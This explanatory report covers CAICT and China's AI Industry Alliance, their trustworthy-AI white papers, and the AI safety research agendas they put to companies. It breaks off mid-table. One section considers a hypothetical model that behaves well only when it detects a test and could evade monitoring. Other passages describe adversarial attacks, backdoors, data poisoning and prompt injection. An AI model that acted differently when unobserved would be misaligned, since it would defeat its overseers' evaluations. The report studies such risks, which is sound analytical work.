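# How CAICT and China's AI Industry Alliance Shape Corporate AI Safety Research

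## CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance and the ministry above them

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes and regulates industry and telecommunications. Its staff write policy papers, help draft technical standards and test products, including AI systems since 2018. CAICT also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), whose several hundred members include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The two organisations publish work on the dangers of AI, test companies' models and collect voluntary safety promises, most prominently in December 2024.

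AI safety research studies how AI systems fail, how people can misuse them and how to prevent both. Much of it has to happen inside the companies that build the largest models, since they have the models, computing power and engineers. Their choice of research problems therefore matters well beyond the companies. In China, CAICT is one of the bodies that tell these companies which problems are important.

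### A telecommunications institute that took up AI

CAICT is several decades older than Chinese AI policy. It began in 1957 as the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, according to its member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group. It became the research institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and of MIIT in 2008, changing its name each time. People in the telecommunications business long knew it as CATR, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and some still used that name when DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018) profiled the institute.

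In a paper for the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), the Chinese government described CAICT as a think tank and research institute directly under MIIT. A company description on the recruitment site Zhaopin lists CAICT as a *shiye danwei*, the legal category for public institutions that the state sets up to provide services, such as hospitals and universities. These institutions belong to the state but are not government departments. Lingua Sinica describes CAICT as both a think tank for the state and a platform for developing industry.

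The ministry used CAICT in developing the 5G mobile networks of the 2010s. MIIT oversaw the trials, which ran through a promotion group it had set up with two other government bodies. CAICT was a key technical certifier, checking whether equipment met performance and other standards. CAICT's experts also helped draft China's Cybersecurity Law, according to DigiChina. They sit on working groups of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and the academy has its own centre for internet law.

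CAICT's white papers, long reports on a technology and its prospects, also have a political use. DigiChina reads them partly as an effort by MIIT to claim a role in new technologies at a time when several parts of the Chinese state were competing to set the direction. MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), written about a white paper that CAICT produced with a research lab of the e-commerce company JD, observes that CAICT often represents the ministry's position. A company can reasonably take a CAICT paper as a hint of MIIT's thinking, though some papers may express only their writers' views. CAICT is not the only body that speaks for the ministry on AI. CSET (2023), in a guide to its translations of Chinese white papers, lists several from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, another think tank under MIIT, which has been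 publishing on AI standards since 2018.

CAICT's budget and sources of funding are harder to establish. Neither DigiChina's profile nor the description on Zhaopin gives a budget or a headcount. Some Chinese public institutions rely on the state budget, while others earn part or all of their income from fees. According to the Zhaopin description, CAICT set up a company in Baoding, a city near Beijing, to commercialise its research, with an instrument factory and test centres for 5G equipment, connected vehicles and the industrial internet. It is unclear whether AI companies supply a meaningful share of CAICT's income. This matters because a tester that depends on its customers' fees has some reason to choose questions that suit them.

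Yu Xiaohui is president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. Wei Kai's name also recurs in CAICT's AI work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists Wei among the leading figures of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in AI safety talks.

### An alliance that began as industrial policy

AIIA launched at a ceremony on 13 October 2017. Cheng (2017) reported in *China calls for AI alliance* that more than 240 companies and institutes had joined, and that institutes such as CAICT would lead. Cheng quoted one speaker, Lin Nianxiu, a deputy director of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. Lin spoke of uniting companies and institutes to improve the whole industrial chain.

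The fullest study of the alliance is *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Luong and Arnold (2021) found that four government bodies led the founding group: the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content. The founding institutions included CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Their task was to help carry out the national AI development plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued that summer and which called for such an alliance.

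Luong and Arnold downloaded AIIA's membership list as of March 2020 and looked up every name on it. The alliance said it had 630 members, but the list had 567. Of these, 511 were companies, 31 were academic institutions and 21 were government entities, a category that included state-affiliated think tanks. Most of the companies had many products besides AI, and 27 were subsidiaries of foreign firms. DeepSeek, now one of the best-known Chinese AI developers, did not yet exist.

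Companies dominate that list, and AIIA describes itself as market-driven. Luong and Arnold doubted this description because state-owned enterprises and government members together made up nearly half of the board's 28 vice-chairs. Their share was 19 per cent among the 189 board members and 9 per cent among the 350 ordinary members. Luong and Arnold inferred that AIIA's activities probably follow the central government's priorities where these differ from what companies want. The inference is plausible, but it rests on the board's composition, not on any record of how the board reached a decision. They also note that state-owned enterprises do not follow every order from above.

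AIIA held national competitions whose finalists received investment, tax benefits, research subsidies and sometimes office space. iDeepWise, which won the medical AI contest in 2018, received 500,000 yuan in cash (about $75,000), 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. Sums like these can determine whether a start-up survives, but they would hardly change the research plans of a company as large as Alibaba.

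Safety became part of the alliance's work later, or at least became more visible later. The working groups that Luong and Arnold mention by name dealt with standards, policy and regulation, and intellectual property. By 2024 AIIA also had a committee on safety and security governance and a working group on science and technology ethics. Both appear in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of the government-linked Chinese institutions whose work most resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. CAICT and AIIA jointly organise these groups, which bring together company staff, academics and people from government think tanks.

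AIIA is a separate membership organisation, though English-language accounts sometimes treat it as part of CAICT. Its vice-chairs include China Mobile and the equipment maker ZTE, which do not answer to CAICT. CAICT serves as its secretariat (*mishuchu danwei*), according to CAICT's own introduction to CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes AIIA as an institution that CAICT manages, which is accurate for the daily work. The two also share people below the level of Yu Xiaohui. Wang's slides in *What we do to embrace the Intelligence new norm* show both organisations' names above a CAICT email address.

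CAICT also houses an AI evaluation laboratory that MIIT has designated a "key laboratory", a label for research units that work under a ministry's direction. The laboratory's website is a section of AIIA's, and until 2024 the header of its pages referred only to CAICT. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* does not treat the laboratory as meaningfully distinct from CAICT. A company that submits a model for testing may therefore deal with the same people under the names of CAICT, AIIA and the laboratory.

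### One word for safety and security

The Chinese name of the committee on "safety and security governance" uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The word can mean that a system does no accidental harm or that nobody can attack or misuse it, so translators have to choose one English word or use both.

The 2025 CnAISDA framework, which CAICT led and published in Chinese and English, translates *anquan* in different ways. In the title it is "security and safety". A promise to test models for *anquan* becomes "security and safety testing", but the next sentences translate the same word as "safety" alone. Passages about data or infrastructure use "security". The association's English name uses "Safety" and puts it before "Development", reversing the Chinese order. Outside translators face the same problem. CSET translated the title of a 2019 Chinese white paper as *Artificial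 Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper*, but its summary refers to security and safety standards.

The phrase "AI *anquan* research" can cover work on stopping a model from explaining how to make a weapon, protecting customer data, keeping politically forbidden statements out of a chatbot's answers, or keeping human control over a very capable system. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the demand in Party documents that AI be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" has historically referred mainly to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. A company's report of a larger *anquan* team therefore does not show whether anyone on it studies loss of human control, even if the English translation uses the word "safety".

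### Who can stop a product

A Chinese company that wants to offer its chatbot to the public has to satisfy CAC. Developers of the large models behind such services must undergo a security assessment, and CAC's filing and registration system is the main form of clearance for generative AI services, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). If the Chinese state were to block a model over safety concerns, CAC would probably make the decision, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

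CAC built this system chiefly to control political content in AI output. Officials call this aim "content security", again using *anquan* for "security". Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes how CAC and the organisations under it have expanded their work over roughly the past two years to also cover psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). In 2025 two of those organisations, TC260 and the cybersecurity coordinator CNCERT, published a classification of risks that includes loss of human control.

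Sheehan calls MIIT "tech support": it leads on the use of AI in industry, co-signs CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, often through CAICT and industry standards bodies. MIIT also writes standards itself. In December 2024 it set up a 41-member AI standards committee that included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). The committee's work includes model evaluation and AI risk management. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reports that more than 500 people attended the committee's plenary meeting a year later, where MIIT's chief engineer called for standards that drive technological progress. MIIT therefore also treats AI risk standards as a way to help the industry grow.

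The roles of CAC and MIIT overlap. CAC is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and under that name it co-issued MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the national plan for AI industry standards. CAICT's experts have long sat on working groups of TC260, which Sheehan places under CAC. Above the individual agencies, the NDRC has been responsible for coordinating AI policy since ChatGPT appeared, though Sheehan could not establish how it does so or how well.

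CAICT cannot license an AI service, fine a company or ban a model. New America's *Profile* (2018), which has the same text as the DigiChina page, credits CAICT in its subtitle with "significant regulatory roles". This refers to its certifying work in the 5G trials and its participation, as an outside technical organisation, in cybersecurity reviews of network products. In those reviews, CAICT supplies technical findings to a process that government agencies control. Its AI tests have no such link to an official decision, since a company can skip them and still apply to CAC.

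Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for a problem in both China and the United States, where the people who know most about testing AI models tend to work in bodies without the power to act on the results. No Chinese agency has clear responsibility for evaluating the most capable models. This limits CAICT but also gives it an opportunity, because a detailed proposal from an institute close to a ministry has few official competitors when no regulator has yet decided what companies must do about a new risk.

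Companies respond to CAICT, which by March 2024 had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that several experts saw commercial motives as an important reason for this, since a company can show its score to potential customers. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) instead stresses MIIT's backing, which it says gives the December 2024 promises particular weight in a country where industry initiatives usually keep close to government priorities.

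Both explanations account for a company taking a test or signing a promise, but it can do either with work it had already planned or that CAC required anyway. Steering its research would mean getting it to study a problem it would otherwise have ignored, or to study a problem sooner or more than it would have. How could an institute with no legal power over a company do that?

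## What the 2021 white paper means by trustworthy AI

The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by CAICT and JD's research lab, JD Explore Academy, lists the properties that a good AI system should have and attaches a field of research to each. CAICT has no legal power, but such a list can give companies a ready-made agenda. According to *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021), CAICT released it during the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, and the dangers listed in the paper included insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions derived from data. This was sixteen months before ChatGPT, when most people encountered AI that recognised faces, ranked products or helped drivers.

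### From principles to tasks

CAICT and JD Explore Academy begin their account with Xi Jinping's statement to a Politburo study session in October 2018 that China had to ensure AI was secure, reliable and controllable. They then turn to the AI principles that the G20 put forward in June 2019 and to similar policies in the European Union and the United States. In their view, governments broadly agreed on the principles by 2021, and industry urgently needed to build them into products.

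In the slides *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023), Wang Yuntao of CAICT started from a compendium of 84 ethics documents from around the world, which converge on transparency, security, fairness, accountability and privacy. Wang complained of "empty talk", cited scholars who accuse companies of "moral whitewashing", and said it is hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems.

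The white paper defines trustworthy AI by five properties: reliability and controllability; transparency and explainability; data protection; clear responsibility; and diversity and inclusiveness. MacroPolo found that these map almost exactly onto a framework the consulting firm Deloitte had published a year earlier, and align closely with the OECD's definition. CAICT therefore gave official Chinese backing to an existing international research agenda and broke it into tasks.

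Wang's chart of the framework divides those tasks among three stages of a product's life: planning and design, development and testing, and operation. Trustworthiness in this sense depends partly on what the company does, such as keeping records and having someone monitor the system after launch. A company could complete every task and still sell an unreliable model if its tests were weak, so much depends on the methods used to assess each property.

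### Reliable and controllable

For this property, the chart includes secure design, protection against attacks on the model, monitoring during operation, and a design that lets a human take over. The tests cover security, reproducibility and robustness, which is the ability to cope with errors, unfamiliar data or hostile input.

Researchers test robustness to hostile input by looking for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause large errors. Wang mentions the Chinese company RealAI, which reportedly unlocked 19 phones with specially made glasses that fooled face recognition. One standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, starts with an image x whose correct label is y. The tester calculates how the model's error L would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then moves every pixel by the same small amount η in whichever direction raises the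 error:

x′ = x + η · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A simple model shows why this works. Suppose a phone multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the results and unlocks if the total is above zero. If the weights average 0.01 in size, changing each pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 can raise the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. A stranger's photograph with a total of −1.5 would then unlock the phone, although a person could hardly tell the altered photograph from the original.

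Developers can add such images to the training data, a defence known as adversarial training. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a survey by eight JD researchers, notes that this may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also distinguishes testing from mathematical verification. A successful attack shows that the model fails at a change of that size, but a tester who finds no attack may have missed one. Verification proves that no change below a certain size can cause an error.

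"Controllable" comes with much less research. The clearest measure in the chart is human takeover, which suits a car or a factory robot. Wang also reproduces four "rulers" for judging trustworthiness, which Tao Dacheng, then head of JD Explore Academy, had presented at a World AI Conference forum. They are stability (defined as resistance to malicious attack), interpretability, privacy protection and fairness. None of them measures whether people can redirect or stop a system.

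### Transparent and explainable

Li and colleagues use "explainability" to mean understanding how a model reaches a decision, and "transparency" to mean disclosing information about the whole system, such as its purpose, data sources and performance. CAICT's framework covers both by having developers explain a system's intent, functions and algorithms, and label it as AI.

Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough for a person to follow. For a deep neural network, researchers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the network near one particular decision. Take a loan application that a network has rejected. The researcher creates several thousand variations of it, with slightly different incomes, debts and payment histories, and records the network's score f(z) for each variation z. The next step is to find the linear formula g that makes this sum as small as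 possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) is larger for variations that resemble the real application, so the formula g has to be most accurate for those. If g subtracts 5 points for each missed payment and adds 1 point for each extra 1,000 yuan of monthly income, the applicant learns that one missed payment lowered the score as much as earning 5,000 yuan less a month would have.

Fidelity is how closely g matches f. Even a high-fidelity formula describes only how the score varies across the applications the researcher tried. It may be wrong for very different applicants, and it doesn't explain the network's internal workings. Li and colleagues concede that how to measure explainability directly and quantitatively remains an unsolved problem, which makes it harder to set a pass mark for explainability than for robustness.

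### Data protection

CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend wider use of federated learning and differential privacy. The summary accompanying the English translation describes both, somewhat loosely, as ways to withstand cyberattacks. Both techniques limit how much private information leaks during and after training, but neither would stop the glasses from unlocking a phone. Removing people's names from a dataset is a weak substitute for these techniques. Li and colleagues cite a finding that 15 demographic attributes were enough to make 99 per cent of the people in a dataset unique.

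Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Suppose two hospitals hold 100 and 300 patient records. A coordinator sends both the same starting model, and each hospital trains it on its own records and returns only the changed parameters. The coordinator averages these, weighting each hospital by its number of records. If one parameter comes back as 2 from the smaller hospital and 4 from the larger, its new value is (100 × 2 + 300 × 4) / 400 = 3.5. The coordinator then sends out the new model and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

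The records never leave the hospitals, but the parameters can still reveal information about them. For example, a hospital with one very unusual patient may return an update that stands out. Some protocols also assume that every participant follows the rules and does no more than try to infer information from the messages it receives. This assumption is safer among hospitals than among commercial rivals.

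Differential privacy puts a limit on what anyone can learn about a single person from a published result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a procedure that adds randomness before it releases an answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer, so the answer reveals little about that person.

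For example, a survey might ask people whether they have an illness and give each person a random device that tells them to answer truthfully with probability 0.75 and to give the opposite answer with probability 0.25. Someone with the illness is three times as likely to say "yes" as someone without it, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. An observer who thought a person had a 10 per cent chance of being ill could raise that to only 25 per cent after hearing a "yes". The survey can still estimate how common the illness is in the group. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes" and p is the true share with the illness, then 0.4 = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), which gives an estimate of p = 0.3.

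Lowering the probability of a truthful answer to 0.55 strengthens privacy by reducing ε to about 0.2, but the researcher then needs far more respondents for an equally precise estimate. Privacy losses also add up, so ten releases about the same people, each with ε = 0.1, guarantee only ε = 1 in total. When developers train a neural network with differential privacy, they usually cap each record's influence on an update and add random noise to the sum. They still have to choose ε, and a company that advertises differential privacy without stating ε discloses very little about how strong the protection is.

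### Clear responsibility, diversity and inclusiveness

The last two properties rely more on management. For clear responsibility, the chart includes records of the training phase, better system logs, defined rights and duties for users, and a way to compensate people for harm. The corresponding test is traceability. If a driver-assistance system brakes for no reason, an investigator should be able to find out which version of the model was running, what the sensors recorded and who approved the release. Li and colleagues treat accountability as the requirement that connects the others, because the people behind a system have to justify how they met each one.

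In technical terms, diversity and inclusiveness mostly mean fairness between groups. The framework includes comprehensive data samples, a range of products for different users, feedback channels and a fairness test. Designing that test requires choosing a definition of fairness, and no algorithm can settle that choice. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs that require heavy lifting, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women can do it. A system that selects exactly those 100 people treats qualified men and women alike, but it hires men at a higher rate. A system that hires 50 of each equalises the rates, but it must turn away at least 10 qualified men even though it has room for every qualified woman. Li and colleagues call the first criterion separation and the second independence, and the two cannot both hold when ability differs between the groups.

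The properties can also conflict. For example, a detailed explanation of a decision may reveal private data, and a measure to improve fairness may make the system less accurate for some groups. Li and colleagues therefore argue for improving the properties together. If each property were tested and scored separately, a company could be rewarded for improving one even though doing so made another worse.

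### What the paper asked for

CAICT wants companies to make trustworthiness part of ordinary management. Wang's slides call for a list of design requirements, testing during development, continuous monitoring and a dedicated team.

Testing was also where CAICT had the most to offer as an organiser of industry. In April 2021, three months before the white paper came out, it launched its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme and invited companies to submit products. MacroPolo thought the emphasis on testing was among the paper's most promising ideas, because the ImageNet contest had spurred progress in computer vision by giving researchers a common score to beat. A robustness benchmark might spur progress in the same way. CAICT could plausibly steer research like this, but in 2021 that was still a prediction, and MacroPolo expected the early tests to be crude.

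CAICT and JD Explore Academy also recommended more legislation and commercial insurance for AI. Insurance could put a monetary value on the properties of trustworthy AI. An insurer that covers accidents caused by a delivery robot has to estimate how often they will happen, and it may charge less if the manufacturer can show good test results. This would work best for frequent, measurable losses, because insurers have little data for setting a premium on rare disasters.

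The 2021 white paper also advises caution about research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human breadth of abilities. Unlike the five properties, which apply to products, this recommendation concerns whether and how to develop a technology that did not yet exist. Wang's chart has no corresponding task or test. National policy soon put more weight on building such systems. In April 2023 the Party leadership stressed the importance of developing general AI, as well as managing its risks, according to AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper*.

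### Where alignment and content control fit

The white paper's five properties do not include alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend, although JD had used the idea earlier. *Trustworthy AI* (Zhou, 2020), an essay by the president of JD's cloud and AI business, listed six dimensions: fairness, accountability, value alignment, robustness, reproducibility and explainability. Zhou classed value alignment as a social responsibility and the last three as technical challenges. He mentioned customer-service chatbots as a case where value alignment mattered.

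Zhou was also the corresponding author of the JD survey, yet value alignment is not one of its requirements. Its definition of accountability uses the phrase "aligned with human values" to describe what the people responsible for a system must be able to justify. In JD's published work, alignment therefore went from being a dimension of trustworthy AI in 2020 to being part of a duty on developers in 2021. The survey, *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023), later appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, a leading journal for reviews of computer science.

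A product recommender shows the gap this leaves. It might resist attacks, protect its users' data and explain each suggestion clearly, while still pursuing clicks at the expense of what its users would want on reflection. Wang's slides address this problem under the name "information cocoon". The remedies include learning from items users dislike and deliberately suggesting unfamiliar categories. These changes are sensible, but they depend on someone noticing the bad outcome. Alignment researchers also want to find out, before that outcome occurs, what a system has learned to pursue.

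Content control concerns what a system may show or say. A chatbot can follow its developer's goals and still produce text that the state forbids, or give bad advice while obeying every content rule. The five properties in the 2021 white paper include no rule about permitted content, which mattered less for face scanners than it would for chatbots.

### The 2023 revision for large models

On 7 July 2023, again at the World AI Conference, CAICT, Tsinghua University and the financial technology company Ant Group released a white paper on progress in trustworthy AI technology and its applications. According to AntTech, its second chapter covers robustness against attacks, explainability, fairness on platforms, the security of data and models, and privacy, all topics that were also in the 2021 paper. The third is about large models and AI-generated content, including security risks, fairness and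 attacks that use generative AI. The fourth describes an assessment system, with tools and cases.

The older framework mainly dealt with decisions, such as whether two faces match. A large model produces open-ended text and images, so a tester has no short list of correct answers. Yijian 2.0, a testing platform that Ant and Tsinghua launched at the same forum, addresses this by using one generative model to attack another. Huanqiu's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0” 可实现用生成式能力检测生成式模型* (2023) reports that the platform generates large numbers of leading questions and checks the replies for hundreds of risks in data security, content security and ethics. The risks include privacy violations, crime, discrimination and ideology. Content control had thus become part of testing for trustworthy AI. Since Ant co-wrote the white paper and also built the tool, the priorities may have come from the company as much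 as from CAICT.

SenseTime and CAICT's *大模型可信赖研究报告*, a December 2023 report on trustworthy large models, goes further. It lists reliability, robustness, security, fairness, accountability and explainability as goals, and sorts the dangers by whether they arise in the software framework, the data, the model or the generated content. Many of the problems are new compared with 2021, including hallucination, where a model invents facts, and prompt injection, where an attacker's text makes a model ignore its instructions. "Controllable" is no longer a named goal, but the word appears in a heading about content, which companies are to control with filters and labels.

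Alignment also returns, with a meaning close to content control. SenseTime and CAICT write that a model's values need to match mainstream social values, and their examples of conflicting content range from ethnic hatred and terrorism to politically and militarily sensitive material. They name reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main method. People rank a model's answers, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The technique works the same way whatever the rankings favor, so a company can use it to discourage dangerous medical advice or political criticism, and would describe both as alignment.

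### A model that behaves well only under test

A model could be accurate, well documented and careful with private data, yet behave well only when it detects signs of a test and pursue some other goal the rest of the time. Such a model would satisfy the white paper's requirements for data protection and could satisfy those for diversity and inclusiveness. Good logs would help investigators assign responsibility after the model had done harm.

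A model whose behaviour in use differs from the behaviour its operators approved would not be "reliable and controllable" in the ordinary sense of those words, but the tests for that property could miss the failure. The model might be very stable by Tao's definition, because no attacker is involved. The broader definition from Li and colleagues includes robustness to unfamiliar conditions, such as the move from testing to ordinary use. But even if a tester tries many unfamiliar conditions, the model may recognise each one as a test. Human takeover would work only if somebody noticed the problem in time and the model did not interfere.

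The model is also not explainable, if an explanation has to give the real basis for its behaviour. The imitation method used for the loan application would not reveal that basis, because fitting a simple formula to the model's answers under test conditions describes only its good behaviour. Finding the hidden condition would require either examining the network's internal workings or comparing what the model does in tests with what it does when it detects no observer. The framework's monitoring in operation could supply the second half of that comparison, provided that the model did not recognise the monitoring as well.

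The 2021 white paper was not about systems that could reason about their own testing, so it would be unfair to treat the omission as carelessness. SenseTime and CAICT raised a version of this concern in a December 2023 report, which warns near the end that some existing methods may well lead to "deceptive" alignment. They say the reward model could learn a deceptive strategy for giving rewards, whereas alignment researchers usually apply the term to the model being trained. They propose research into automated alignment systems that match human judgement and can supervise models on a larger scale. Their chapter on industry practice describes tests with hostile prompts, misspelled words, altered personal attributes and malicious questions, but no test that compares how a model behaves when it does and does not suspect it is being evaluated.

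## The research problems CAICT puts to companies, 2022 to 2026

In its 2018 white paper on AI security, CAICT argued that China's research on protecting AI lagged behind its research on applying it. In the excerpts published in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), CAICT called for more investment and for AI and cybersecurity companies to study attacks and defences. It listed risks ranging from insecure software to unemployment, and counted censorship and opinion monitoring among AI's useful security applications. CAICT's later reports are more specific about what a company should do.

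### Companies help to write the agenda

In its January 2026 report, CAICT cites an AI security framework from 2022 as one of its foundations. The edition by 魏, 魏 and colleagues (2020), *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）*, is dated December 2020, so 2022 may refer to a revision or be a mistake. CAICT's security institute wrote that edition with Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, the start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau. Its stated purposes include helping companies decide how much to invest in AI security and suggesting directions for research and development.

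魏 and colleagues ranked research topics by the number of papers that an academic search engine returned in November 2020. Adversarial examples had the most, with 17,370, followed by poisoned training data (13,100), explainability (10,300) and backdoors (9,800), which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Federated learning, differential privacy and deepfakes each had fewer than 6,000. This is the nearest CAICT has come to a numerical ranking of safety problems, but it measures what researchers were already studying, so a neglected problem would come last however dangerous it was.

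The framework's eighth topic is flaws in the open-source software that developers use to build models. According to 魏 and colleagues, 360 was first to raise this topic, while American researchers were first to raise the other seven. They add that 360 had found 24 of the 37 flaws then on record in Google's TensorFlow, and they mention RealAI's commercial tool for testing image models. Both companies co-authored the agenda, which drew attention to their own specialities.

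For the companies expected to follow it, the framework has five levels of capability, adapted from a scale used in ordinary cybersecurity:

1. Build security into the system's design.
2. Add fixed defences around the system.
3. Have specialists monitor it and respond to incidents.
4. Collect intelligence about new threats.
5. Trace attackers and take legal action against them.

Each level is harder to reach than the one before and brings less security for the money. 魏 and colleagues thought that existing techniques could support only the first two levels, and that universities and industry would have to work together to develop techniques for the rest.

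Feature squeezing is an example of a fixed defence. To check a photograph for tampering that fools face recognition, the system makes a copy with fewer colours and smoother pixels, then runs the model on both. A large difference between the results suggests an attack, because the smoothing often removes an attacker's small, carefully chosen changes.

One risk in the framework is that a designer may give an algorithm the wrong objective, so that it harms its surroundings while carrying out its task. Alignment researchers study a similar problem. The framework's techniques for algorithms cover robustness, fairness, explainability, intellectual property and evaluation, but none is a method for choosing a better objective.

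CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* treated trustworthiness and safety as one of three main subjects, alongside technical innovation and engineering. The next detailed scheme for companies came after chatbots had changed the industry.

### The 2024 scheme: organise, identify, assess, respond

CAICT published *人工智能风险治理报告*, a report on AI risk governance, in December 2024, the same month as the AI Safety Commitments. CAICT argued that companies had to do more themselves because new AI products appear faster than laws can be written. It divided AI risks into inherent and derived risks. Inherent risks come from a system's data, model, software or hardware, as when a model leaks its training data. Derived risks come from how a system is used, as when a fraudster uses a properly working model to imitate someone's voice.

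The scheme begins with how a company organises its risk management. Managers agree on principles, set up a risk team under a named leader, train staff and write an emergency plan. They also check suppliers, whose software or data may contain flaws.

The team then identifies risks by looking for poisoned or unlawfully obtained data, testing the model with hostile inputs and searching the software for known flaws. A red team attacks the system while a blue team defends it. Since some attacks will be too new for any test to include, CAICT also recommends continuous monitoring and attention to users' complaints.

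To assess a risk, a company estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Suppose a chatbot has a 4 per cent chance each year of leaking customer records, and a leak would cost 5 million yuan. The expected loss is 200,000 yuan a year. A filter that lowers the chance to 1 per cent cuts the expected loss by 150,000 yuan a year, so it is worth buying for 50,000 yuan. CAICT wants companies to also count legal penalties, lost reputation and harm to society. The company then compares each risk with the level it will accept and gives it high, medium or low priority.

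A company can avoid a risk, reduce it, insure against it or accept it. If a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and the company cannot reduce it soon, CAICT advises delaying or cancelling deployment. Otherwise the company applies its safeguards, measures the remaining risk and repeats the process as circumstances change.

Ranking dangers by expected loss works best for frequent losses. In 2026 CAICT conceded that the probability of incidents such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. A company that uses this method could neglect such a risk because it has no reliable number for it.

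In 2024, CAICT mentioned weapons among the risks to humanity, cited OpenAI's statement that its o1 model increased the danger of misuse, and summarised a warning in *Science* from leading AI researchers about extreme risks. It did so in the chapters on how people around the world understand and manage AI risk, but the chapter of instructions for companies has no test for weapons-related abilities or loss of human control.

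### The technical problems in the 2026 report

In January 2026, CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a study of AI safety governance. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Postal Savings Bank of China and several other organisations for their help. The report mostly describes problems that a company would meet when building or selling an AI product.

The first problem is polluted training data. A model can absorb private information, falsehoods or deliberately planted triggers from its data and reproduce them later. CAICT cites a Tsinghua University study which found that 46.6 per cent of the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models was polluted. The vocabulary is the set of text fragments from which a model builds sentences. Fragments usually enter it because they appear often in the data, so spam phrases in the vocabulary suggest that spam was common in the data, but the figure does not measure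 how much of the data was polluted.

Such faults are difficult to trace because the models are opaque. A model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and engineers cannot easily work out which ones caused a particular answer. CAICT had been concerned about opacity since 2018. By 2026 it was also describing abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, which developers can neither predict in theory nor precisely control in training.

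Hallucination is the problem for which CAICT gives its own measurements. In tests by its AI institute, language models hallucinated in more than 10 per cent of outputs, and multimodal models, which also handle images or sound, in more than 30 per cent. CAICT does not say which models it tested or how hard the questions were, so the figures cannot be taken as error rates for everyday use. If a bank's chatbot did give false answers 10 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, a customer who asked five questions would have a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one false answer (1 − 0.9⁵).

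Shi Lin, who heads the safety and embodied intelligence department at CAICT's AI institute, explained why models hallucinate at a forum that Huanqiu covered. A model tends to choose likely words, whether or not the answer is correct, so one wrong word makes further wrong words more likely. Shi distinguished between invented facts, answers that contradict the conversation, and mismatches between media, such as a picture that does not fit its description.

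According to CAICT, some software for building AI agents trusts any request that appears to come from the same computer, without checking who sent it. An attacker may be able to exploit this to run programs on the machine remotely. CAICT is building a database of AI vulnerabilities, with a procedure for outside researchers to report them.

CAICT also warns of emotional dependence, in which people withdraw from others because a chatbot is so attentive. It suggests measuring how long users talk to the system and how emotionally involved they become, then changing the system's behaviour when there are signs of a problem. Time is a crude measure of dependence because someone may spend hours with a chatbot to learn a language. Developing a better measure would require research with psychologists as well as engineers.

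### A bank's chatbot under the 2026 scheme

CAICT calls its 2026 scheme "two horizontals, three verticals". The horizontals are management and technology. Both apply to each of the verticals, which are the stages of developing a model, deploying it in a system and using that system.

| | Development | Deployment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Management** | Set the model's purpose and acceptable risks | Choose where to run it; test before launch | Track risks and meet legal duties |
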